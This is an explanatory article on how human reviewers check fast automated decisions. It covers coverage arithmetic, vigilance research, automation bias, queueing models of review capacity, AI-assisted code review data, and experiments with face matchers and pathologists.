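# Pairing Human Reviewers and Automated Systems to Verify Fast-Moving Decisions

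## What human checking of fast automated decisions involves

Human checking of automated decisions means having people examine a machine's decisions, with the power to confirm, change or stop them. Lawyers and engineers often call it "human oversight" or "human in the loop". Organisations use it where software approves payments, removes posts, matches faces or runs commands on a computer. Checking is difficult in all these cases because the software works much faster than people can read.

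In an invented example, a payments platform makes 60,000 automated decisions an hour, each to allow or block a payment. Of these, 0.5%, or 300 an hour, are wrong. Allowing for some slack, the platform's staff complete 600 two-minute reviews an hour, and they catch 60% of the wrong decisions they see.

Six hundred reviews cover 1% of the decisions. If the platform picks the 600 at random, they contain errors at the same rate as everything else, so 3 of them are wrong. The staff catch about 1.8 of those 3 in an average hour. The other 298 or so, out of 300, take effect. In symbols, for N decisions with an error rate e, a share c that people review and a share r of the errors in front of them that they catch:

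errors that escape = N × e × (1 − c × r) = 60,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.6) = 298.2

Because c and r are multiplied, improving the reviewers' accuracy hardly helps while c stays at 1%. Flawless reviewers would catch 3 errors an hour and leave 297 uncaught. Reviewing every payment would take 2,000 hours of work each hour, a hundred times what the platform has, and reviewers who still caught 60% of errors would miss 120 an hour. The formula holds only when payments are selected at random. A platform that can identify doubtful-looking payments can catch many more errors with the same 600 reviews.

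### The parts of the arrangement

| Term | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision | What the system proposes or does without a person | Let a payment through, or block it |
| Reviewer | A person who checks an automated decision and can confirm, change or stop it | Staff who spend two minutes on a case |
| Decision window | The time between a decision being proposed and its taking effect or becoming irreversible | Must exceed two minutes plus any wait in the queue |
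| Coverage | The share of all decisions that a person reviews | 1% |
| Catch rate | The share of wrong decisions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer identifies as wrong | 60% |
| False overturn | A correct automated decision that a reviewer changes to a wrong one | Left out of the arithmetic so far |
| Escaped error | A wrong decision that takes effect because no one reviewed it or the reviewer missed it | About 298 an hour |

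A person can prevent an error only if the decision window is long enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build and test software, says the window must be longer than a competent reviewer needs. Actions that fail this condition should run within limits people have set beforehand instead of going to a review queue. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes sixteen known instances in which Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than one second before a crash, giving the driver full authority over the car but no time to use it. A payments platform can lengthen its window by holding payments, but this makes customers wait.

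Counting the cases reviewed can give a misleading measure of coverage. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) also measures coverage in time, dividing the reviewer time available by the time needed to review every case at the depth the institution requires. For the invented platform, that is 1,200 minutes divided by 120,000, again 1%. When time is short, staff can leave cases unread or read every case less thoroughly, and managers can choose between these without noticing. If the platform's 1,200 minutes were spread over all 60,000 decisions, each would get 1.2 seconds, and management could report 100% coverage even though reviewers were checking almost nothing.

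False overturns can add up even when they are rare, because nearly every decision in a random sample is correct. Of the 600 payments, 597 were decided correctly. If the staff wrongly changed 0.3% of those, they would introduce about 1.8 errors an hour, as many as they catch. Whether the review is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, since letting a fraud through may do far more damage than delaying an honest payment.

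### Before, during or after the decision

A person is *in the loop* when each decision waits for that person's approval. A person is *on the loop* when decisions take effect automatically while the person watches and can step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term *over the loop* for someone who reviews results only afterwards, as samples or totals.

Writers define "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop" differently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, including many people whom others would describe as on the loop. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language model applications, uses "on the loop" for a person who supervises aggregate behaviour, which is close to what other writers mean by "over the loop". A contract or policy that requires "a human on the loop" therefore needs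 to state whether that person can stop an individual decision, and whether they can do so before it takes effect.

If the invented platform's staff had to approve every payment, it would have to slow down to 600 payments an hour or accept the 1.2-second reviews. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. *LAAF* similarly distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the reasoning. Overload and fluent output both push people towards ceremonial review. The same framework cautions that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have taken place under simulated conditions.

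A member of the platform's staff who is on the loop would have to monitor nearly 17 decisions every second. Nobody can follow that many, so in practice the person watches alarms and summary figures, and depends on whoever designed them. Reviewing decisions afterwards removes the time pressure, but staff then find out late about harm to an individual. That delay is tolerable if the platform can release a blocked payment the next morning, and much less so if the money has gone to a fraudster who has emptied the account.

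Adding a person at any of these points does not by itself combine the strengths of people and machines. Crootof and colleagues call the belief that it does the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that the combination introduces new errors through bungled handovers, poor interfaces and reviewers who aren't trained for the job. They also point out that correcting errors, which is all the payments arithmetic measures, is only one reason for having a person there. An organisation may also want someone to justify the decision to the person it affects, to slow the process down or to be held responsible.

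The problem arises in several largely unrelated fields. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, network security analysts sift through large numbers of alerts, most of them false positives. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than thirty states that had air, rocket or missile defences with human-supervised autonomous modes by 2016. They also list high-frequency trading among the fields where the lack of any law requiring a person discourages firms from including one. Software agents, which plan and carry out tasks on computers, raise the same problem. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster and at greater scale than reviewers can meaningfully scrutinise.

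### Attention during long watches

The 60% catch rate in the example is invented, but psychologists have known since the 1940s that attentive, well-trained people miss things they are looking for. In 1943 Norman Mackworth began studying why the Royal Air Force's airborne radar observers failed to notice German submarines. The observers watched for a small blip during long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. Although they had every reason to try hard, they missed more blips the longer they watched.

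Mackworth reproduced the task in a laboratory. A pointer moved round a blank face in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which the observer had to report. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more gradually after that. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, puts the drop in the first half-hour at about 10%. Psychologists call the ability to keep watch for rare but critical events *vigilance*, and its decline over time the *vigilance decrement*.

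Lack of effort does not seem to be the main reason vigilance declines. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, while a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Researchers still dispute the nature of the decline after some 75 years of study. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one when in doubt, or simply stop looking for a while.

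On the invented platform, one payment in 200 is wrong, so a reviewer checking randomly selected payments without a pause would encounter an error about every 6 hours and 40 minutes. The classic laboratory curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce come from watches with about 30 signals an hour, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals less accurately as the signals become rarer. The comparison is discouraging but loose, because a reviewer has to open and answer each case, whereas Mackworth's observers mostly sat and waited. Hemmerich and colleagues use "vigilance" only for low-intensity watching and call continuous, active processing "sustained attention". Mackworth's results apply most directly to someone on the loop, watching a screen where little happens.

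### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used Mackworth's finding in a broader argument about control rooms in process plants. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer can't automate. Usually that means watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

People struggle to monitor an automated plant and to take over when it behaves abnormally. After about half an hour, nobody can effectively watch a display where little happens, so the plant needs alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who has only monitored for a long time takes over clumsily, just when the plant's abnormal behavior requires more skill than usual. An operator who has to act at once also lacks a feel for the current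 state of the process, which those who ran plants by hand used to get by arriving 15 to 30 minutes early.

Bainbridge argued that if people can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it more quickly than a person, taking more factors into account and using more exact criteria. An operator therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", because a plant that uses the computer to make up for inadequate human judgement has no clear reason to prefer the operator's view when the two disagree.

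The argument is strong, but it depends on its first condition. Nobody has fully specified what counts as harassment in a post, and a person reading one may notice something the rules left out. A reviewer can also get information the system never had, for instance by calling a customer about a strange payment. And checking is impossible only in real time. If the platform holds a payment for ten minutes, a two-minute review becomes feasible again, for as many payments as the staff can get through.

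Bainbridge also concluded that if a person must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training their operators.

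### Automation bias

In the 1990s, a group of psychologists around Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens when a machine also gives advice. Their *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) discussed "automation bias" in cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, they tested pilots in simulated flights and defined the term as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People with this bias tend to follow automated advice, or to overlook what the system did not flag, despite evidence to the contrary. It has caused harm ranging from false legal accusations to deaths, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

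Automation bias takes two forms. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves a payment because the screen recommends it, even though the account name plainly does not match the invoice. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the screen highlights the amount and the country, and the reviewer checks both but overlooks an altered account number further down. A wrong payment that never reaches a reviewer results from a gap in coverage rather than an error of judgement.

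*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to 100 events. One group had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves, which suggests that ordinary inattention was not the cause. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted.

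Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this very well, because the students relied on it even though they estimated its reliability at about 81%, below the actual 94%. Removing the aid would not have helped them overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

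## Working out how many decisions people can check

How many decisions people can check depends on how long a proper review takes. Any arrangement has to satisfy a capacity rule:

decisions sent for review × minutes per proper review ≤ reviewer minutes available

On the invented payments platform, 600 two-minute reviews an hour need 1,200 minutes of staff time. The two minutes have to cover everything a reviewer does with a case. *Flow-by-Flow*, which applies the rule to patent offices, courts and scientific journals, divides this work into recognising the kind of statement or problem, judging it, and acting on the judgement. More accurate software may shorten the judging, but it doesn't shorten a follow-up phone call to a customer.

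An organisation can use its own records to estimate how long a proper review takes. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends plotting daily workload against reviewers' mistakes, such as wrong approvals and decisions that someone later reversed, with a separate plot for each type of case. Managers then keep the workload below the point where mistakes start to rise, and use seeded errors to detect any later decline in accuracy. The method is sensible but untried, and the paper presents the capacity rule as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

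### What happens when the work exceeds the limit

When overloaded staff skip or rush cases, the problem may not appear in the records, because an organisation learns mainly about the errors its reviewers find. If rushing cut the catch rate on the invented platform from 60% to 30%, reviewers would log 0.9 wrong payments an hour instead of 1.8, and a manager could easily conclude that the software had improved.

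Patent examination provides good field evidence of how shorter reviews affect decisions. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) followed individual US examiners through 1.4 million applications. The Patent Office allows examiners less time per application as they rise through the pay grades. In artificial intelligence, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at one of the junior grades to 23.4 at the top. As their time fell by roughly half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to argue. Their grant rates also rose, by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points.

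The law helps explain the direction of the change. An examiner who gives no reason for refusal has to grant the patent, so an unfinished search ends in approval. The same would happen on a payments platform that releases every payment unless a reviewer objects.

Promotion to the highest grades cuts examiners' hours and also lets them sign off work alone, but earlier promotions cut the hours without changing this supervision. Frakes and Wasserman, who later published the study in a peer-reviewed journal (2017), inferred that the additional patents were weaker from their lower rates of renewal and of citation by other patents, without re-examining them.

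Hiring raises the limit, but the workload may eventually exceed it again. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, if review work grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. The calculation concerns institutions that must accept whatever the public submits. A payments company can always stay within the limit because it chooses how many cases its software sends to staff, but its coverage then falls as payments grow. If the invented platform's traffic doubled and its staff did not, coverage would drop from 1% to 0.5%.

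### Why a live queue needs slack

In a live queue, where each case waits for a person to review it before it takes effect, the workload has to stay well below reviewers' full capacity because cases arrive unevenly. Reviewers can't save spare minutes from quiet periods for busy ones, when some cases have to wait. A team with every minute booked has no free time to clear a backlog. Staff who check a sample of yesterday's decisions can work much closer to full capacity, because no payment is waiting for their review.

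Utilisation is the amount of review work that arrives divided by the amount staff can do in the same time. If the invented platform receives 1,200 minutes of review work an hour and its staff can do 1,500, utilisation is 80%. The other 20% is the slack already set aside in the example.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model teams that check AI-generated work, using a result from the early 1930s called the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. It gives the average time a case waits before anyone starts on it:

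W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × S

- W is the average wait, excluding the review itself.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is utilisation. It equals the number of cases arriving per hour multiplied by S in hours, and it must be below 1, or the queue grows without end.
- v measures how much handling times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean: 0 if every case takes equally long, and 1 if the standard deviation equals the mean.
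- S is the average time for which one case occupies the team. For a team that supplies several hours of attention in each hour, it is the attention a case needs divided by the attention the team supplies per hour.

Waits grow sharply in crowded queues because the first fraction rises from 1 at 50% utilisation to 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The table applies the formula to the invented platform, with v set to 1 and the staff treated as a single reviewer who takes 4.8 seconds per case.

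| Reviews arriving per hour (invented example) | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 80% | 19 seconds |
| 675 | 90% | 43 seconds |
| 735 | 98% | 4 minutes |
| 745 | 99.3% | 12 minutes |

Increasing the load from 735 to 745 reviews an hour triples the wait. At 750, the staff have no spare capacity and the queue never stabilizes. Treating the team as one fast reviewer overstates the wait for people working in parallel, but a real team's wait also rises steeply near full capacity. At 745 reviews an hour, a platform that can hold payments for only ten minutes would often miss its deadline, even though the staff could in principle do all the work.

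Big teams with short cases can run nearly full, but small teams with long cases need more slack because the wait also grows in proportion to S. A lone fraud specialist with one-hour cases, 80% utilisation and the same variability would have an average wait of 4 hours, compared with 19 seconds for the platform's general staff. Each queue therefore needs its own slack calculation, especially the one for senior reviewers. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend measuring the capacity of the scarcest group of reviewers instead of counting all staff.

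The formula also assumes that cases arrive independently, but real cases often come in bursts, for instance at deadlines or shift changes. An approximation for such queues, most accurate near full load, replaces the 1 in (1 + v) with the squared variation of the gaps between arrivals. That figure is 1 for independent arrivals. If it were 4, the platform's four-minute wait at 98% utilisation would become about ten minutes.

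### How faster work can lengthen a queue

Because of the factor (1 + v) / 2, two teams with the same average handling time can have quite different queues. Bartolucci and Vivo use this to compare a team that completes each office task by hand with one that checks drafts produced by an AI system. Checking takes less time than doing the task, but reviewers miss some errors, and the failed work comes back to them later.

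In one illustration, a manual task takes one hour on average and varies little (v = 0.10). With AI assistance, the team spends half an hour checking each draft. In 15% of cases, an error slips through and the task needs rework, which takes about 2.3 hours on average. AI-assisted tasks therefore take about 0.85 hours on average (0.5 + 0.15 × 2.3), which is faster than manual work but much less predictable (v = 1.25).

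At 0.5 tasks an hour, manual utilisation is 50%, and the formula gives 1 × 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 hours of waiting. AI assistance lowers utilisation to 42.5% but lengthens the wait to 0.74 × 1.125 × 0.85 = 0.71 hours. At busier times, the wait is shorter with AI assistance than with manual review.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait, manual | Wait, AI-assisted | Wait plus handling, manual | Wait plus handling, AI-assisted |
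|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours | 1.55 hours | 1.56 hours |
| 0.76 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours | 5.95 hours | 3.96 hours |

Rare long tasks add so much waiting time because they delay every task behind them. A task that takes six times as long as another delays about six times as many later tasks, each for about six times as long. It therefore adds about 36 times as much to total waiting time, but only six times as much to the team's workload. At 0.9 tasks an hour, this effect matters less than the average time saved by AI assistance, because that saving raises the team's free capacity from 10% under manual review to 23.5%.

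Comparing only waiting times makes the AI-assisted route look worse than it is. At 0.5 tasks an hour, its longer wait almost exactly offsets its shorter handling time, so a task takes about 1.55 hours from arrival to completion on either route. The illustration shows that a lower average handling time doesn't guarantee a shorter queue, but not that customers would be noticeably worse off.

AI assistance can also let an overloaded team catch up, within limits. When 1.1 tasks arrive each hour, the manual team in the illustration can never catch up. The model's equations imply that it could if it sent more than about 61% of tasks through the AI-assisted route. Above roughly 1.18 tasks an hour, the team would fall behind even if it sent every task that way, because checking and rework still take 0.85 hours per task.

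These calculations are accurate only if they count all the rework. If customers, auditors or another department have to deal with the missed errors, the team's figures will understate the total time AI assistance takes. On the invented platform, about 298 wrong decisions an hour take effect. If one in ten led to a complaint that took the same staff half an hour, complaints would take about 890 minutes of staff time an hour, roughly three-quarters of the time the platform has planned for reviews.

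### Why reviewers check less when the queue is long

So far every draft has received the same half-hour check. Bartolucci and Vivo also consider a reviewer who glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. In their model the best policy is to check a draft only if

chance of an error > cost of reviewer time / (review skill × loss from an escaped error)

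Review skill is the rate at which checking reduces the remaining risk. At a rate of 2 per hour, half an hour of checking reduces the risk to about 37% of its starting level, and a full hour to about 14%. Reviewer time is valued by the delay that a little more checking adds to every other task in the queue, not by wages, so its value rises as the queue gets busier. Weighing time against harm in a similar way can also help decide which cases to send to a person.

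The illustration sets the loss from an escaped error at 2, so the threshold is the cost of reviewer time divided by 4. At first, most drafts have moderate warning signs, the cost of reviewer time settles at 0.426, and the threshold is 0.106. Reviewers pass a draft unchecked if its chance of containing an error is below 10.6%. Bartolucci and Vivo then make risky drafts more common while keeping the arrival rate at 0.75 tasks an hour. Riskier drafts need more checking and create more rework, so the queue lengthens. The cost of reviewer time rises to 1.316 and the threshold to 0.329.

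A draft with a 20% chance of an error now gets no checking, down from about 19 minutes, and one with a 50% chance gets about 13 minutes, down from 46. Reviewers in the model stop checking a draft once its remaining risk falls to the threshold, so even the drafts they check go out with a 32.9% chance of an error.

With these values, the equations show average checking time falling from about 32 minutes per draft to about 21, even though the drafts are riskier. The share of drafts with an error that checking misses rises from about 9% to about 32%, partly because more drafts contain errors to begin with.

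The reviewers in this result judge risks correctly but skip checks because checking would delay everyone else in the queue. Adding capacity or sending fewer tasks would solve this kind of problem, but training reviewers to distrust the machine would not, because automation bias plays no part in the result.

All of this is a model, and Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers to illustrate it. They did not estimate them from a workplace. The main assumptions are that:

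- tasks arrive independently at a constant average rate, and nobody gives up waiting;
- one pool of interchangeable reviewers does all the work, and AI drafts cost no human time to produce;
- errors occur at random, and nobody places them where reviewers are unlikely to look;
- missed errors return to the same team, and longer checking makes them rarer but no less costly;
- in the threshold calculation, reviewers estimate each draft's risk correctly, and enough checking would find any error.

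Several of these fit a payments platform badly. Fraudsters who learned the threshold could keep their payments just below it, so Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some inspections random. The risks in the threshold illustration are also very high. A typical draft in the first scenario has about a 35% chance of containing an error, compared with 0.5% for a payment on the invented platform. A platform could use the reasoning but would have to measure its own values.

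### What happened at a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company that sharply increased its output with AI tools. The data cover January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before a developer merges it into the main code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

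The company reached its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking.

| Approximate share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
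| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were reviewing more changes than before. If the percentages and the growth figure share a baseline, the number of pull requests with a human review more than doubled, while the number without one rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. A silent approval doesn't prove neglect, since the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. Either way, it puts the reviewer's name on the change, no matter who is held responsible if the review was only nominal.

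Delays in the queue roughly followed the waiting-time formula. He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first work on a change to its completion. The slowest tenth of changes took longer than a threshold that rose to nearly 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that received a written human comment, the threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company shortened its overall delays by letting work bypass careful human review, including through automatic approval, rather than by doing that kind of review faster.

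He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The proportion of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were busier in general, but they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are mildly reassuring, but reversals and quick fixes only reveal problems that someone notices soon. They don't reflect slow damage to the code or many of the defects customers run into. Some errors may also take longer to surface when fewer people read the code.

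The study can't show that the lighter review was safe, or that AI tools alone caused it. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and He and colleagues describe the company-wide review trends without estimating their cause. The company also decided which changes to label as AI-written, and may have labelled safer ones more often. The setting was also favourable, with unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories. The data don't test the Bartolucci–Vivo threshold either, because nobody recorded how risky each change looked to its reviewer. If reviewers mainly skipped safe changes, the loss of scrutiny was smaller than the percentages suggest.

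Evidence from other software projects is mixed. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. The rate of human review held steady at about 80% for changes with no trace of AI. It was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. The review rate was below 30% among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators". Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI coding agents came into use, so part of the difference predates those agents.

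An organisation can decide in advance how to respond when its reviewers have too much work. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and each time period. When the work exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the automated system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. To spot overload early, managers can track how long approvals have been waiting and how much time reviewers spend on each one. In addition, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output, choosing in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer review.

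## Whether people catch machine errors when time is short

An organisation that can't add reviewers may give its current reviewers less time for each case. Time pressure could affect their work in three ways. They may be right less often when they work without a machine (lower *unaided accuracy*). They may move further or more often towards the machine's answer (more *reliance*). They may also go along with the machine more often when it is wrong (more *error acceptance*).

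Reviewers can rely more on a system without accepting more of its errors, although people often treat the first as proof of the second. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who always follows it will be right just as often but will catch none of its errors. To catch an error, a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong and then keep to that view despite the machine's advice. Time pressure could interfere with either step.

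### Accuracy without a machine's help

In most experiments, people working without automated help are less accurate when hurried, although the time limit at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the task. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reviews earlier work on deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger. In one experiment, people were right about 60% of the time after seeing the faces for 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% after two seconds, and unlimited time made little difference beyond that. In others, people did worse with two seconds than with eight or ten. Professional facial examiners also did worse with two seconds than with thirty.

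Time pressure increases missed targets more than false alarms, and misses are the more worrying mistake for anyone whose job is to find errors. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had people search X-ray images of bags. Accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure. It fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags that contained a target and by 4.0 points on bags that did not.

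### Matching faces in two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues measured all three effects in one experiment. They recruited 129 adults in the United States through an online research platform and showed each one 78 pairs of faces, half of which matched. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants then answered "same" or "different" and rated their confidence. After that, they saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

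The simulated system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3%, and the experimenters told participants so. It made six errors, two at each viewing time. To make the errors realistic, Hua and colleagues chose pairs that had been difficult for a real recognition system.

Help from the system raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9% overall. The table breaks this down by viewing time. Its figures for first answers are calculated from averages that the paper reports.

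| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Pairs on which participants changed their answer | Relative fall in accuracy on the system's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |

Participants working without the system were almost five points less accurate at the shortest viewing time than at the longest. The system reduced that gap to about two points, so it helped hurried participants most.

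Participants also relied on the system more after a shorter look, changing their answers more often. Hua and colleagues point out that much of this increase arises because people who are wrong more often also disagree more often with an accurate system, which gives them more occasions to change their minds. Judging from the published figures, participants gave way in roughly half of their disagreements with the system, whether they had seen the faces for two seconds or ten. The shorter look may therefore have given them more errors to correct without making them more deferential.

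The result for error acceptance is less clear. When the system was wrong, its advice made participants less accurate at every viewing time. Hua and colleagues had predicted that accuracy would fall most at the shortest viewing time. The last column of the table shows a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Each viewing time included only two system errors, giving 258 answers per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

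The system may not have swayed hurried participants more strongly, but they still caught fewer of its errors, partly because fewer of them had the right answer to begin with. When their first and final answers were taken together, participants were significantly less accurate on the pairs the system got wrong if they had less time. The figures also imply that their final answers to these pairs were worse after two seconds than after ten.

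### How a person can make a good system worse

Participants with help were less accurate than the system alone at every viewing time. Someone who copied all 78 of the system's answers would have scored 92.3%, about 13 points more than the average participant.

If a is the system's accuracy, f the share of its correct decisions that people wrongly overturn, and r the catch rate, then:

accuracy of the pair = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × r

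The first part counts the correct decisions that survive review, and the second counts the errors that people put right. The pair does better than the system alone only if the errors caught outnumber the false overturns:

(1 − a) × r > a × f

In this experiment the system made 12 correct decisions for every wrong one, so the catch rate had to be more than 12 times the rate of false overturns for participants to correct more errors than they introduced. The published counts show roughly how far they fell short.

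| Out of 78 pairs | System alone | System with an average participant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions that stood | 72 | About 60 |
| System errors put right | 0 | About 1.6 |
| Final answers correct | 72 | About 61.5 |

The 12 or so false overturns account for the whole loss. Missed errors can't by themselves make a pair do worse than the machine, because the machine alone would have made the same errors. People can make up for false overturns only by catching errors, and even a participant who caught all six errors would have done worse than the machine after overturning 12 correct decisions.

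Participants had trouble telling good advice from bad. They switched to the system's answer about half the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and about 40% of the time when it was wrong and their first answer was right. Whether they switched seemed to depend more on their own confidence. Participants who had been guessing switched on 30% of the pairs the system got right and 33% of those it got wrong. Those who had felt sure switched on 6.7% in both cases.

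The faces had disappeared by then, so participants could check the system's answer only against their memory of the pair. A reviewer who can reopen the case and look for evidence is in a better position. Even so, Hua and colleagues cite several other face-matching experiments in which people who had a system's help did worse than the system alone. In one, the system was always right, but participants still scored below 100%.

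When a system is accurate, even a low false overturn rate can cancel out the errors that reviewers catch. On the invented payments platform, a rate of 0.3% is enough to do this. The rate was about 17% in the face-matching experiment, although matching faces is a different task from reviewing payments.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Wrong advice can also sway specialists, not just untrained volunteers who might be bad at the task. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images without help, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit.

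The AI system improved the experts' performance overall and reduced the harm that time pressure had done in the unaided round. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without help gave a wrong estimate after wrong advice. Of these, 19 were among the 280 estimates made under a time limit and 19 were among the 280 made without one.

The time limit therefore had no visible effect on how often this happened. When it did happen, hurried experts ended up further from the true percentage, but that comparison rests on only 19 cases in each group, and Rosbach and colleagues did not show that the difference was more than chance. The equal counts also don't rule out an effect on frequency. If the estimates are treated as independent, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the rate could have risen from 7% to 11%.

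Experts often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and the same expert may well give a somewhat different estimate two weeks later. Some of the 38 reversals might therefore have happened without any advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment again to measure how strongly the AI estimate pulled the experts towards it. A common measure for this purpose is the *weight of advice*:

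weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. The weight can't be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates how much the AI estimate and the expert's own each influenced the final answer. The experts gave their own estimates slightly more influence than the AI's. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, but the experts' own estimates still counted for slightly more.

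Rosbach and colleagues interpret this pull as *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Their figures would also fit sensible behaviour because, as they note, giving advice a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. If the AI system was more accurate than the experts, the experts may have given its advice too little weight.

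More experienced experts, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI system. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A manager who asks reviewers how confident they feel could therefore be misled, because some of that confidence may come from the machine.

Counting reversals leaves out cases in which the person and the machine are both wrong from the start. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, which it calls *false confirmation*. The machine's wrong advice agrees with the person's wrong first judgement, so the person has no reason to look again. The paper describes an earlier study of doctors assessing the risk of repeated ear infections. Almost none of the doctors revised a wrong decision after the AI system confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

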